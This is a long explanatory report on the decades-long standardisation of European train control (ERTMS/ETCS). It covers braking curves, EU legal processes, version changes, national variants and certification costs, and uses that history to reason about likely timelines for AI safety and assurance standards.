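# What decades of European train control standardization predict about timelines for AI safety standards

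## Train control, technical standards and AI assurance

The European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) is the European Union's single system for train control and railway radio. The rail industry and the European Commission began work towards it in 1989, hoping to replace about 30 incompatible national systems. EU law now requires ERTMS for most new equipment, but only a small share of Europe's track has it.

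Few other safety standards have as long and well-dated a record as European train control, with so many governments trying to adopt the same complex, software-based technology. Governments and standards bodies are now trying to establish similar common rules for artificial intelligence, under which outsiders would check whether AI systems and their developers are safe. Nobody knows how long that will take. The railway dates are one source of evidence, though an imperfect one, because a train computer does one job and a general-purpose AI model does many.

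### Why trains need a control system

Steel wheels have little grip on steel rails, which makes rail transport efficient but trains slow to stop. In a worked example in the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), a high-speed train running downhill at 300 km/h needs 7.5 km to stop after the first prompt to brake. No driver can see that far ahead, so railways use signals to keep trains apart and to warn drivers to start braking well before the place where they must stop. Because drivers sometimes miss signals, railways added equipment that supervises the driver and can apply the brakes.

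Each country developed its own train control systems. Germany has PZB and LZB, France has KVB and Spain has ASFA; EU law calls these older systems Class B systems. A locomotive that runs from Germany into France therefore needs equipment for both countries, and the European Court of Auditors' *A single European rail traffic management system* (2017) notes that some locomotives need several systems even within a single country. An adapter between the systems is possible, but they differ in more than radio frequencies and plugs. According to the European Railway Agency, they assumed very different safety margins for braking, and often nobody could tell how much of a margin belonged to the track and how much to the train.

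### One journey under ETCS

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the part of ERTMS that supervises a train's speed and stops the train if the driver does not. In another of the Agency's examples, a train of three coaches runs at 160 km/h down a gentle slope towards a point where it must stop.

The train first needs to know how far it may go. Part of this information comes from balises, flat devices fixed between the rails. According to the European Commission's *Subsystems and Constituents of the ERTMS*, a balise has no power supply of its own. The antenna under a passing train energises it, and the balise sends back data such as its position, the speed limits and the gradients ahead. On a line with ETCS Level 1, balises connected to the signals also transmit the movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a given point. On a Level 2 line, the train reports its position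 to a radio block centre, which receives information from the signalling equipment about which routes are clear and sends the movement authority by radio. Between balises, the train tracks its own position, typically with wheel sensors and radar.

The on-board computer then calculates a braking curve, the highest speed from which the train could still stop at each point along the way. At a constant deceleration *a*, a train moving at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so the curve is a parabola that ends at the stopping point. The slope of the track changes *a*, and so does caution about the brakes. For a train with a fixed set of coaches, and on the most cautious assumption about wet rails, the calculation is

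guaranteed deceleration = nominal deceleration × K_dry × K_wet

where both factors are normally below one. K_dry allows for brakes that perform worse than their nominal figure on dry rails, and K_wet allows for the loss of grip on wet ones. The train operator supplies the factors. The infrastructure manager, the body that runs the track, chooses how much certainty to demand; in this example the chance that the train brakes worse than K_dry allows is one in a hundred million. So a common European formula still leaves a safety decision in national hands.

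Several times a second, the computer uses the braking curve to calculate when it must act. In the example, the driver gets a first indication 2,107 m before the stopping point and has nine seconds (400 m) to start braking. A driver who ignores it gets a stronger visual and audible warning and four more seconds (178 m). ETCS then applies the emergency brake, with about 1,530 m left to cover errors in speed measurement, the delay before the brakes take effect, and the stop. The specification fixes both time limits for this kind of train, so drivers get the same time in every country.

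Small choices in the specification affect line capacity. If the driver instead enters the same train's braking power as a single percentage, a method designed for trains whose make-up varies, the first indication comes 2,464 m before the stop. The extra 357 m means fewer trains can share the line.

ETCS works only if both the track and the train are equipped for it. A locomotive without an ETCS antenna cannot read a balise, and a locomotive with full ETCS equipment still needs the national system on any line without balises. Infrastructure managers pay for the track equipment, and train operators pay for the equipment on their trains. An operator that buys ETCS must also keep its old equipment until every line on its routes has changed over, while an infrastructure manager gains little from converting a line that few ETCS trains use. The European Court of Auditors found that the investment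 generally brought no immediate benefit to those who had to pay for it.

### How a technical text becomes binding in the EU

The EU sets compulsory railway specifications through Technical Specifications for Interoperability (TSIs). Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/797* (2016), the Commission asks the EU's railway agency for a draft, a committee of member states gives its opinion, and the Commission adopts the result as law. The current TSI for train control, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1695* (2023), applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass it. The Commission requested the draft in January 2020, received it in June 2022 and adopted the regulation in August 2023, so even revising an existing TSI took three and a half years.

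The 2023 regulation is compulsory for new equipment, but it applies to equipment already in service only in listed cases, such as a renewal or an upgrade. The directive also lets member states seek exemptions, for instance where compliance would make an upgrade economically unviable, and a complete request is approved automatically if the Commission does not decide within four months. A TSI can therefore be in force for decades while old equipment legally stays in service.

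Harmonised standards, by contrast, are voluntary. The European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write them at the European Commission's request. Their legal advantage is the presumption of conformity. Once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, cites a standard, authorities must presume that a product built to it meets the matching legal requirements. According to the Commission's guidance on AI standards, this moves the burden of proof to the authorities. A company may use another method, but it must then demonstrate compliance itself.

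Fire safety on trains shows how the levels fit together. The directive requires designs to limit fire and smoke, a TSI sets specific requirements for rolling stock, and a harmonised standard describes one way to meet them. Shift2Rail's *Start-up activities for Advanced Signalling and Automation Systems* (2020), a guide from the EU's rail research partnership, gives the rule of thumb that a TSI covers whatever everyone must do in the same way, and companies choose their own methods for the rest. But a standard becomes mandatory when a TSI refers to it as strictly necessary. The EU's AI Act, its 2024 law regulating AI by degree of risk, relies on voluntary standards. The first, on quality management, took legal effect in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

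In the railways, notified bodies do much of the checking. These are independent organisations that member states designate to assess products against EU rules. A notified body follows a train control project from design through manufacture to final acceptance, including the points where the new equipment meets the rest of the railway, and then issues a certificate. The applicant signs its own declaration based on that certificate, and a safety authority or the EU agency authorises use. Shift2Rail stresses that the authority should not redo the notified body's work.

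### What AI assurance means

AI assurance is evidence, checked by someone other than the developer, that an AI system or its developer meets stated safety requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding form of it for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would use deep access to confidential information to verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

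The AI Act treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, so Article 17 requires a company that sells it to run a quality management system. The British standards body BSI (2026) points out that this system must cover the reporting of serious incidents. The evidence might be a written procedure, a log of complaints and failures, and copies of the reports the company sent to the authorities. An assessor could sample the log, decide independently which entries were serious, and check that each of those has a matching report. A missing report would count against the company.

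Train control has numerical safety requirements. Under the 2023 regulation, random failures of the on-board ETCS equipment may cause the hazard of a train exceeding its safe speed or distance no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour. That is about once in 114,000 years of continuous running, a rate too low for any test to demonstrate directly. Manufacturers have to show through analysis and a documented risk process that they meet the target, and an accredited independent body assesses the process and its results. Railway assurance therefore also depends on documentation and expert judgement, but engineers work to an agreed number. The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, has no such target at its centre; CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for how an organisation manages quality.

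Another difference is that approval of a train type generally has no expiry date, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want audits to lapse automatically once the audits' assumptions no longer hold. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, which they considered the peak of practice in January 2026, to AAL-4, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, so if a law had required those levels then, no auditor could have certified that a company met them.

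### Six milestones

How long a standard took depends on which event counts as the end. This report compares the railway and AI records using six dated steps, which have no legal standing.

| Milestone | In train control | In AI assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Public authorities commit to a common system and start the work | A public authority asks for a common text |
| Agreed text | Drafters settle a version that manufacturers can build to | Drafters settle a version that assessors can check against |
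| Binding date | The law obliges new lines or trains to comply | The law obliges developers to comply |
| First certified use | A certified system carries ordinary traffic | An independent body certifies a developer or system |
| Wide adoption | Half of the target network runs on ETCS | Half of the developers in scope hold valid certificates |
| Retirement of the old systems | Railways switch off Class B equipment | Authorities stop accepting separate national or company schemes as substitutes |

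The threshold of one half is arbitrary, but dating wide adoption requires some threshold. The starting point is also debatable. The European Court of Auditors traces the idea of ERTMS to 1989 and the first law to 1996, so the choice between them changes every interval measured from it by seven years. The steps don't always come in this order either. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, two years before the first standard written to support it. A programme can also lack a step. In 2017 the auditors found that there was no EU deadline for switching off the national train control systems.

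### What "binding international standard" can mean

The phrase covers three different achievements. The first is a standard that is binding within one bloc, as a TSI is in the EU. Such a standard crosses many borders, but a single legislature backs it and a single court can enforce it.

Mutual recognition requires less shared law, because each jurisdiction keeps its own rules and accepts certificates from the others. The railway directive applies a strong version within the EU, where a member state may not repeat checks that another has already made against identical requirements under identical conditions. Yet according to the 2023 regulation, certified trains and certified track sometimes still fail to work together, so it keeps additional compatibility checks as a temporary measure. Recognition between separate legal systems, with no common court to settle disputes, would face at least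 as much difficulty.

The most demanding meaning is a standard that binds every state hosting a frontier developer, which at present includes at least the United States and China. No legislature covers both, so the standard would need a treaty or matching national laws, and one refusal would defeat it. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best, and under that definition a new company in a new country could add another government while the talks are under way.

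## From a shared plan to a binding specification, 1989–2002

Under EU voting rules, a majority could overrule a reluctant government, which made agreement easier than it is for states negotiating a treaty. European governments still needed about 13 years to turn a shared plan for train control into a legally binding specification.

### Railways and manufacturers start work, 1989–1995

The shared plan for train control grew out of high-speed rail. At the request of the Council, where national ministers meet, the Commission brought together governments, railways and manufacturers to draw up a master plan for a European high-speed network. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/48/EC* (1996) dates the request to December 1989. According to RailwayPeople's *European Rail Traffic Management System*, an account on an industry website, a decision by transport ministers that month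 led the Commission to start analysing the problems of signalling and train control.

The railways took up the engineering through their worldwide association, the International Union of Railways (UIC), and its research institute. In June 1991 their experts issued the first list of functions that ETCS should perform. Manufacturers based their products on this list, according to *ERTMS* (2019), a guide from the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF). Nine signalling companies had formed a consortium, Eurosig, and agreed to develop a common on-board computer (Eurocab), balise (Eurobalise) and radio link (Euroradio).

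Agreement on paper came well before joint work. *Dealing with standardization in liberalized network industries* (Laperrouza and Finger, 2008), based on interviews with railways, governments and the EU's railway agency, found that the railways did most of the work among themselves until 1996 or 1997, and gives 1996 as the year when industry joined. Poul Frøsig, who managed the UIC's ETCS project, recalls in *Meeting the challenges of a more standardised railway* (Global Railway Review, 2017) that the team soon saw it could not succeed without strong EU support. The member states then chose to concentrate on high-speed lines. Frøsig gives this as one reason Europe still had no unified system 25 years later, since most trains run on other lines.

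In August 1995 the national railways of Germany, Italy and France founded the ERTMS Users Group to show, through pilot projects, that ERTMS could work across borders. The Spanish, Dutch and British railways joined soon afterwards, and the six ran seven pilots, according to *20 years of working together in rail* by the group's managing director (Ruesen, 2015). They finished the last pilot in 2005, three years after the specification became law.

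### What the engineers had to agree on

Frøsig's team had to specify the on-board computer, the balise and radio links, the driver's display, the change from the old systems to the new one, and common operating rules. They could not settle these one at a time, because a decision about one often forced a decision about another.

When a train approaches a red signal on a Level 1 line, the on-board computer supervises the train as it slows to a stop. If the signal then turns green, the train cannot receive the new authority until it passes the balises at the signal, which it will never reach if it has to stop short of them. The designers therefore let the driver continue below a low "release speed" while watching the signal beside the track. This requires a message from the balise, a speed limit in the computer, an indication on the display and a rule that tells the driver when to look outside.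 A railway can also lay extra balises before the signal so that the train receives the new authority earlier.

The engineers also had to define how ETCS works where the common equipment is missing. On a line with no train control that the train can use, the on-board computer works at Level 0, where it enforces a maximum speed and the driver follows the national signals. On a line with an older national system, the train can carry a specific transmission module (STM), which picks up that system's information and translates it for the ETCS computer. The train then gets roughly the protection that the old system offered. The specification also has operating modes, separate from the levels, which set how closely the computer supervises the driver at a given moment. In full supervision, the computer has a movement authority and complete data about the track ahead. During shunting, it does little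 more than enforce a speed limit.

Old operating rules made this harder. Rail Engineer's *the steer to future success* describes how each country's rules become part of its railway culture, so that engineers are tempted to adapt new technology to the rules instead of adapting the rules to the technology. Ruesen similarly told Railway Technology that railways look alike, but in detail "they are completely different from each other".

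### Who could block an agreement

The Commission published its proposal for a directive in May 1994, and the Council adopted it on 23 July 1996, after two readings in the European Parliament. An annex listed "ERTMS characteristics" as a basic parameter, alongside track gauge and supply voltage. The ministers therefore committed to ERTMS by name years before its specification was finished. New high-speed lines and trains would have to be compatible with the common system once the EU had adopted one.

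The directive gave the drafting to a joint body of railway companies, infrastructure managers and manufacturers, and the member states chose the European Association for Railway Interoperability (AEIF). Its drafts went to a committee of member states, which voted by qualified majority, with larger countries holding more votes, so no single government had a veto. If the committee rejected a draft or reached no opinion, the Commission had to take the matter to the Council. If the Council did not act within three months, the Commission could adopt the measure itself, unless a simple majority of ministers had voted against it.

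A government that lost the vote could still protect some of its own projects. The directive allowed exemptions for projects already at an advanced stage when a TSI came out, for networks cut off from the rest of Europe, and for some upgrades of lines with unusual dimensions. In these cases the government only had to notify the Commission and give its reasons. It needed the Commission's approval only when it argued that compliance would make an upgrade uneconomic. Governments had until April 1999 to write the directive into national law, but according to Laperrouza and Finger, Belgium and Spain did so in 2000 and France and Italy in 2001.

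Even with majority voting, one technical objection could take two years to resolve. In July 1997 Sweden told the committee about a problem with the radio frequency and field strength that passing trains use to power balises. AEIF confirmed in October that the whole system depended on this interface, and presented an analysis in February 1998. Several governments then asked for a review of every radio frequency that train control would need. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 July 1999* (1999) fixed the frequency at 27.095 MHz and limited the field strength at ten metres, to keep balises from interfering with other radio equipment. It also reserved two frequency bands for railway radio. By then the Commission was warning that further delay would disrupt the ERTMS tests and hold up several high-speed lines.

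The participants wanted different things from the common system. The Commission wanted to open the markets for equipment and train services. According to the directive's preamble, national rules tied railways to suppliers in their own country, and those suppliers needed an open European market to compete abroad. Laperrouza and Finger found that suppliers could see standardisation as a threat, because higher prices from captive national customers might be worth more than the savings from a larger market. Managers at the large national railways were often lukewarm too, since a common system would make it easier for competitors to use their tracks. Governments building high-speed lines, notably those of Spain and Italy, kept the project moving, but their construction timetables clashed with the slower work of harmonisation.

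Laperrouza and Finger conclude that without political pressure ERTMS could have stopped at the end of its first phase. Part of that pressure was partial EU funding for ERTMS projects in several countries and later for some of the first commercial lines. The railways contributed specialists. Suppliers lost money on pilot lines, and by 2008 those losses had left them reluctant to invest in further versions of the specification.

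### The rescue, 1998–2000

By 1998 the pilots in Italy, Germany and France were diverging. Antonio Laganà, president of the Users Group, told a conference in 2000 that its three founding railways had "a different understanding of concepts". According to Railway Gazette, which reported his remarks, two working groups set out at the end of 1998 to rescue the project.

One group was Europe's main signalling suppliers, who had formed an association called UNISIG that summer. Frustrated by the lack of direction from the railways, they decided to write a technical specification that governments could put straight into law. The Users Group, which by now had six members, worked out a common set of functional requirements and approved the suppliers' text. The 1991 plan had been for manufacturers to build what the railways specified, but now the manufacturers were writing the detailed specification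 and the railways were checking it against their needs.

This went much faster. UNISIG delivered a preliminary version, Class P, in April 1999 and completed the specification that autumn. In Madrid on 25 April 2000, the chairman of the UIC and the vice-chairman of UNIFE, the European railway manufacturers' association, handed the agreed version, Class 1, to Loyola de Palacio, the Commission's vice-president for transport.

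Testing was still at an early stage. A Spanish project, EMSET, had begun to check whether equipment from different suppliers worked together. In 1999 a train running between Vienna and Budapest had shown for the first time that Level 1 could work across a border. Swiss engineers began night-time trials of Level 2 between Olten and Lucerne three weeks after the Madrid ceremony. But Railway Gazette pointed out that none of this was yet "for real", and that only a handful of locomotives had the equipment.

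The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 March 2001* made the agreed specifications the basis for train control on new high-speed projects and provided for revisions after the pilots. Engineers ran further trials in Italy that year, and the railways and suppliers approved a revised version, 2.2.2, in February 2002.

### The first binding text and what it left open

The Commission adopted the first TSI for train control on 30 May 2002, together with five others for high-speed rail. It was due to take effect six months after the Commission notified the member states, so around the end of the year.

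Laperrouza and Finger explain that European standards could take five to ten years to write, so the drafters of TSIs put detailed specifications in the annexes instead of waiting for them. This made the TSIs longer and more technical than anyone had planned, but it prevented the slower standards bodies from delaying the law.

The *Commission Decision of 30 May 2002* also left a great deal to individual countries. Existing lines could keep their old equipment, and renewals of that equipment fell outside the rules, although the European Commission encouraged governments to apply the TSI to them anyway. The Commission listed 17 national signalling systems in an annex, three of them for information only, and told operators what they needed to know to run trains alongside them. Each country remained responsible for approving the STM for its own system, and each government drew up its own implementation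 plan. Some provisions offered a choice of technical solutions so that railways could pick one compatible with what they already had.

Operations stayed partly national as well. Countries set some values that the on-board computer uses, such as the maximum speed on an unequipped line. The Users Group began drafting common rules for drivers and signallers only after the specification was ready, and a country that added ETCS to its existing signals might still need its own rules. The specification also did not fully settle braking curves or the layout of the driver's display. The copy of the Commission's 2012 revision on the legal database Lexploria lists both as open points for the older version of ETCS, closed only in Baseline 3.

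These gaps probably made agreement easier, because no railway had to give up its existing equipment or rewrite all its rules at once. But the text that became binding in 2002, after 13 years, was incomplete, and agreeing on common braking curves and a common display took another decade. Including that work, the process took about 22 years.

### Where the time went

Subtracting the dates gives these intervals:

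| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Council request, December 1989 | Railways' functional requirements, June 1991 | 1 year 6 months |
| Functional requirements, June 1991 | Agreed Class 1 specification, April 2000 | 8 years 10 months |
| Agreed specification, April 2000 | TSI adopted, May 2002 | 2 years 1 month |
| TSI adopted, May 2002 | TSI in force, around the end of 2002 | about 6 months |
| **Council request, December 1989** | **TSI in force, around the end of 2002** | **about 13 years** |

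The Commission adopted the TSI 5 years and 10 months after the directive of July 1996, and it took effect a little over 6 years after the directive. If the decision of March 2001 is counted as the first binding text, the time to adoption is 14 months shorter.

Nobody recorded how much of that time went to politics, engineering and testing, which overlapped. Laperrouza and Finger describe the years up to 1997 as mainly engineering and those from 1998 to 2004 as mainly politics. The dates suggest a slightly different split. Passing the directive took 26 months, but engineers kept working throughout, so a faster vote might not have brought the TSI forward. Testing and revision took up most of the two years after April 2000. The Commission adopted the TSI about three months after the revised version was ready.

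Most of the delay fell between 1991 and 1998, when several groups were designing and testing parts of the system without a complete common specification. UNISIG then completed its specification in little more than a year, partly because its members had already spent seven years working on the Eurobalise, the on-board computer and the pilot projects. Drafters of an AI standard could hope for a similar pace only where comparable technical groundwork already exists.

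### What participants expected

At the time, the people involved thought trains would soon be using the system. In May 2000 Railway Gazette expected several Level 1 and Level 2 routes to be fully operational within three years. It called Level 3, in which trains report their own position and confirm that no coach has come loose, "a long way off". RailwayPeople described EU countries as ready to make ERTMS compulsory for all new signalling, not only on high-speed lines.

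The Commission was more concerned, warning in the 2002 decision that ETCS relied on computer equipment with a much shorter life than traditional signalling, so the system could become obsolete before most of Europe had installed it. It also expected separate national projects to be expensive, and promised to coordinate a European plan.

The directive required an assessment of costs and benefits for every draft TSI, and AEIF supplied one with its draft. But the European Court of Auditors later found that nobody had estimated the overall cost of deployment. British planners did estimate costs for their own network, and RailwayPeople reproduces their figures. If Level 2 raised capacity by 7.5%, it would cost £99.2 million for each life saved. Including the lives saved when travellers switched to rail from other transport cut this to £13.8 million, and adding benefits for track workers cut it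 to £12.5 million. With a 10% gain in capacity, it fell to £9.9 million. The estimate depended far more on assumptions about how people would travel than on how well the equipment would stop a train.

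## Changing versions and national variants, 2002–2016

The TSI of 2002 required railways to build to a specification that engineers were still correcting. Railways that complied early bought equipment that later versions made obsolete. Countries also adapted the common system to their own signals and rules. In 2017 the European Court of Auditors reported that no on-board unit in the EU could run on every line equipped with ERTMS. It also found compatibility problems even within the Netherlands.

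### Versions of the specification

The specification consists of many documents, which engineers group into baselines. The EU's railway agency defines a baseline as a "stable kernel" of functions and performance (ERA, 2023). A baseline release consists of one version of each document listed in the TSI's annex. Manufacturers build each train or line to a particular release.

| Version | Year | Main changes |
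|---|---|---|
| 2.2.2 | 2002 | First binding specification |
| 2.3.0 | 2007 | General revision |
| 2.3.0d | 2008 | Corrected errors found in operation; last release of Baseline 2 |
| Baseline 3 | 2012 | Added functions, common braking curves and a common driver's display |
| Baseline 3, Maintenance Release 1 (3.4) | 2015 | Corrected more errors and added functions |
| Baseline 3, Release 2 (3.6) | 2016 | Added a more efficient form of radio data and corrected more errors |

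The Commission made version 2.3.0 mandatory in March 2007, according to doc.surf's *European Train Control System*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article. Several railways used this version for their first large installations, and experience on those lines led to version 2.3.0d, where the "d" stands for "debugged".

Railways wanted new functions as well as corrections. In July 2008, the year of Baseline 2's last release, the Commission and the rail associations signed a memorandum that defined extra functions for the next baseline, partly to speed up installation on existing conventional lines.

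The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 6 November 2012 amending Decision 2012/88/EU* (2012) put the extra functions into law as Baseline 3 but did not withdraw 2.3.0d. A project had to apply one of the two sets of specifications, so two versions of the European standard were legally valid at the same time. Earlier that year the Commission had acknowledged that the safety requirements in the existing TSIs left "room for interpretations".

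Baseline 3 became law before the means of testing it were complete. In a 2015 decision, the European Commission corrected errors in the 2012 legal text and was still asking the agency to publish test specifications for Baseline 3 "as soon as possible". Release 2 followed in 2016, and a year later the auditors noted that it still contained errors. They also found that the TSIs had changed every two years on average.

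### Old trains on new lines

The Commission required that Baseline 3 trains be able to run on Baseline 2 lines. A Baseline 2 train cannot run on a Baseline 3 line, because the line may send messages that the train's older computer cannot interpret. Railways could therefore avoid most problems by upgrading their trains before their track. But an infrastructure manager that moves to Baseline 3 first shuts out every operator that has not yet upgraded its trains.

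Even running new trains on old lines needed care. The European Commission describes a Baseline 3 train as able to use Baseline 2 track with no technical or operational impact. According to ERA assessments quoted in Global Railway Review, however, compatibility "requires active management" and depends on railways following certain recommendations. The ERTMS Users Group, the infrastructure managers' engineering group, was still updating its guidance on the subject in June 2024. *Baseline 2 trackside for Baseline 3 trains* (2024) runs to 16 pages and covers details such as balises in narrow curves.

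The promise of compatibility also covered only versions from 2.3.0d onward, so countries that had installed earlier ones had to convert their lines. Spain and Italy adopted ETCS early and had to redo much of their work. Spain built its first ETCS lines to a variant of 2.2.2, and at the time of the audit it still had to upgrade 1,049 of its 1,902 km, or 55%. It also had to upgrade 158 of its 362 equipped vehicles to keep them in use. Italy had to upgrade 366 km of high-speed line with versions older than 2.3.0d before new trains could run there.

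### A journey from Germany to northern Italy

Suppose a freight company owns ten identical locomotives with version 2.3.0d, all certified and authorised in Germany. It wants to run them through Switzerland to Novara in northern Italy, crossing the Italian border at Domodossola. The prices below come from real projects.

The first obstacle is the baseline. Italy chose Baseline 3 for its conventional lines, so the locomotives cannot run on the line to Novara if it has Baseline 3, even though their certificates are valid. In a German project that the auditors examined, upgrading from 2.3.0d to Baseline 3 cost an average of about €270,000 per locomotive, and at that rate ten upgrades would cost about €2.7 million.

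Each country also has its own settings, such as the maximum speed on unequipped line, which balises at the border send to the train. The specification provides for these differences, so they should cause no trouble. Differences in how engineers have designed the line are harder to handle.

One railway lays extra balises before a signal to tell a braking train early that the signal has turned from red to green. The Italian infrastructure manager instead uses a trackside radio unit on the line between Domodossola and Novara. Both solutions comply with the European specification, but a locomotive that has only run on lines with extra balises may never have used the radio function.

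*The Economic Burden of Non-Standardisation of ERTMS in European Railways*, a 2026 white paper from EIM, the association of European infrastructure managers, describes this as a general weakness of the specification. The specification often contains more than one "brick" for the same operational problem, so two countries can choose differently and both remain nominally compliant. EIM calls the result national "specification walls".

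The company must therefore show that its locomotives work with this particular line, in what the TSI calls an ETCS System Compatibility (ESC) check. Certification does not cover this because it tests the train and the track separately. Each check sets out what the track transmits, how the train moves, what the driver does and how the on-board computer should react. In one scenario on the Novara line, the train might brake for a red signal, receive a new movement authority by radio, and be allowed to speed up again.

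Lines that need the same set of checks share an "ESC type". Train operators pay about €600,000 to €800,000 per check for each type, according to IRG-Rail's *Network access challenges following the deployment of ERTMS* (2024), a survey by Europe's rail regulators. For a fleet of ten locomotives, one check adds €60,000 to €80,000 per locomotive, bringing the total for each to between €330,000 and €350,000. A company with a hundred locomotives would pay only €6,000 to €8,000 per locomotive for the same check, so the system favours large fleets.

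To use Italy's high-speed lines later, the company would need further checks, because those lines belong to other types. Italy's regulator objected to the number of types. The infrastructure manager planned to cut its test scenarios from 22 to 11, and it aims to have a single type for all its lines with radio units like those near Novara.

### What new versions cost

The auditors examined a Dutch project that fitted 2.3.0d to freight locomotives able to run under several national systems. It cost €663,000 to €970,000 per locomotive, including compulsory upgrades, and the owners expected to pay for another upgrade once the infrastructure manager moved to Baseline 3. In the German project, the original installation cost €420,000 to €630,000, so the €270,000 upgrade would add 43% to 64% to the cost of equipment that was only a few years old.

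After the audit, the cost of an upgrade rose from €200,000 in 2018 to €400,000 in 2022, according to findings by the Commission's deployment team that EIM reported. Leasing companies gave IRG-Rail somewhat lower figures of €300,000 to €350,000 to move from version 2.3 to the latest version, and €200,000 to €300,000 to move from version 3.4. They called the second range theoretical because they did not expect suppliers to have 3.6 products for these locomotives before 2027.

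A software upgrade costs this much partly because ETCS is a safety system. Suppliers say that any change means testing and certifying the whole system again, according to a summary of their position printed with Jackson's (2026) conference report in Railway Gazette International, *Co-operation is key to rapid deployment*. New requirements have also pushed existing processors to their limits, so a seemingly simple software update can require new hardware. The operator also loses revenue during the weeks the locomotive spends in the workshop.

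Some upgrades had nothing to do with the specification. When Alstom took over Bombardier's railway business, it decided to keep only its own ETCS product. Owners of Bombardier's Traxx locomotives had to replace the entire on-board system before they could receive further upgrades. This was extremely expensive because the connections between the locomotive and the ETCS computer were not standardised.

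Most leasing companies that spoke to the regulator wanted to freeze the specification at Baseline 3 for at least ten years. Simon Fletcher, a former chief standardisation officer at the UIC, made a similar plea in *A retrospective perspective* (Global Railway Review, 2025). He wrote that most of those involved had thought version 3.4 was stable until plans for 3.6 and a new railway radio reopened the question.

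### Certification and repeated checks

The auditors found that certifying and authorising a line or an on-board unit took one to two years on average. Applicants usually work with the national safety authority from the start of a project, long before they apply, and the length of this unofficial stage largely determines how long the whole process takes. According to Railway Supply's *The cost of retrofitting trains with ETCS has doubled*, a later Commission study found that certification could take up to four years.

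Getting a system approved in several countries took longest. EIM reports that national safety authorities each validated systems that others had already approved, and argues that this duplicated effort without making trains safer. The railway directive banned repeating identical checks, but this gave little protection because national variants made the requirements and conditions differ between countries. An authority could reasonably argue that a test on another country's track was weak evidence of how the system would perform on its own.

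The authorities also had some reason to be cautious. When the European Commission revised the TSI in 2016, it listed four possible reasons why certified trains and track fail to work together: gaps in the specifications, different interpretations, design errors and faulty installation. A European certificate could not rule out all of these on a particular line. EIM may be right that most repeated checks found nothing new, but an authority that skipped one would have relied on a specification that the Commission described as incomplete.

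Suppliers could have shortened the process by sharing what they learned. The auditors found that suppliers usually did not make errors public, so engineers in one country could spend time on a problem that engineers in another had already solved.

### The agency's growing powers

The EU set up the European Railway Agency in 2004 to develop the TSIs. The agency could recommend changes but not impose them. By 2015 the Commission was calling it the "system authority" for ERTMS, meaning the body that maintains the specification, but national authorities still decided which trains could run.

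That changed under a package of laws the EU passed in 2016, which also renamed ERA the EU Agency for Railways. From mid-2019 ERA authorised vehicles for use in more than one country and issued EU-wide safety certificates to train operators. It also began to examine infrastructure managers' plans for new ETCS lines before they signed contracts, to catch incompatible designs early. The auditors welcomed this but doubted that ERA had enough staff or could spot every compatibility problem from tender documents.

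EIM counts 80,000 vehicles that ERA has authorised since June 2019, 83% of them for more than one country. Each of these multi-country authorisations replaced separate national decisions with one European decision.

Jackson reports that at ERA's conference in April 2026, a senior Commission official cited a 2025 study that found more than 150 country-specific variants of ETCS. ERA's executive director, Oana Gherghinescu, said there were still "too many interpretations of the standards". ERA's new powers have clearly not come close to eliminating the variants, but without a comparable count from 2019, it is unclear whether they have reduced the number.

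One reason is that ESC checks fall outside ERA's vehicle authorisation. Sixteen countries run them, each in its own way. Infrastructure managers decide what their lines require, and ERA publishes these requirements in its *ESC/RSC Technical Document*, which had reached version 36 and also lists the types that railways have cancelled. Global Railway Review searched ERA's rules for the checks and found no procedure for settling disputes, so a manufacturer and an infrastructure manager who disagree about a result have to negotiate.

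ERA has also struggled to keep up with its duties. An evaluation the Commission adopted in November 2025 found that limited resources were holding the agency back, according to Railway News' *ERA & EU Rail* (2025).

Infrastructure managers had to submit their first definitions for these supposedly temporary checks by January 2020. The 2023 TSI required ERA to study how to phase them out. A survey, workshops and a working group followed, but the working group ended early, against the railways' wishes. In July 2026 four associations of operators, leasing companies and infrastructure managers (AERRL, ERFA, CER and EIM) concluded that a complete and immediate phase-out was "not a realistic objective". Their *Position Paper on ETCS System Compatibility Checks (ESC)* (2026) instead proposes a shared register of tests, compulsory reuse of results, and a review of each new ESC type within three years.

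At a meeting with the associations on 2 September, ERA argued that railways had come to treat every check as a physical test, although a check could often be done on paper (ERA, 2026). For a paper check, the infrastructure manager would describe a situation on its line in detail, and the supplier would confirm how its equipment reacts. ERA also wants to go through the existing lists with infrastructure managers and drop unnecessary checks. The main agreement was to make more use of the existing option of checking compatibility on the ETCS equipment itself, so that the result can be reused for other vehicles.

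### Who caused the variants

EIM's May 2026 white paper divides the blame among three groups. Infrastructure managers wrote national operating and engineering rules into their contracts, sometimes out of habit and sometimes because an old network or its maintenance required them. Suppliers developed products for individual projects instead of one European range, and sometimes left out functions described in the TSI. Safety authorities added national requirements when they approved the equipment.

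EIM represents the infrastructure managers, so its criticism of them carries some weight. It says suppliers will inevitably produce different solutions if two managers apply different rules to the same function, and it blames poor specification rather than the suppliers. It therefore wants railways to agree on common operating rules before engineers finalise the next technical specifications. Frøsig's team had listed common operating rules among its tasks in the 1990s, but much of that work is still unfinished.

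Suppliers agree that their customers' requirements raise costs more than anything else. Hitachi Rail's *Costs and risks of ETCS trackside projects* (2026) describes how a supplier on a single project has to satisfy European law, national rules, and the customer's own requirements, and work within the limits of the old equipment. But suppliers reject the Commission team's finding that limited competition has also pushed up the price of on-board equipment, and point out that at least seven companies sell it.

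Nobody can say how much each group contributed. EIM admits its analysis is qualitative, because companies keep their costs confidential and have no common way of comparing them. The variants also reinforce one another. A supplier that makes 50 units for each of 20 national markets has higher costs than one that makes 1,000 identical units, and a newcomer must develop products for all 20 markets before it can compete with established firms.

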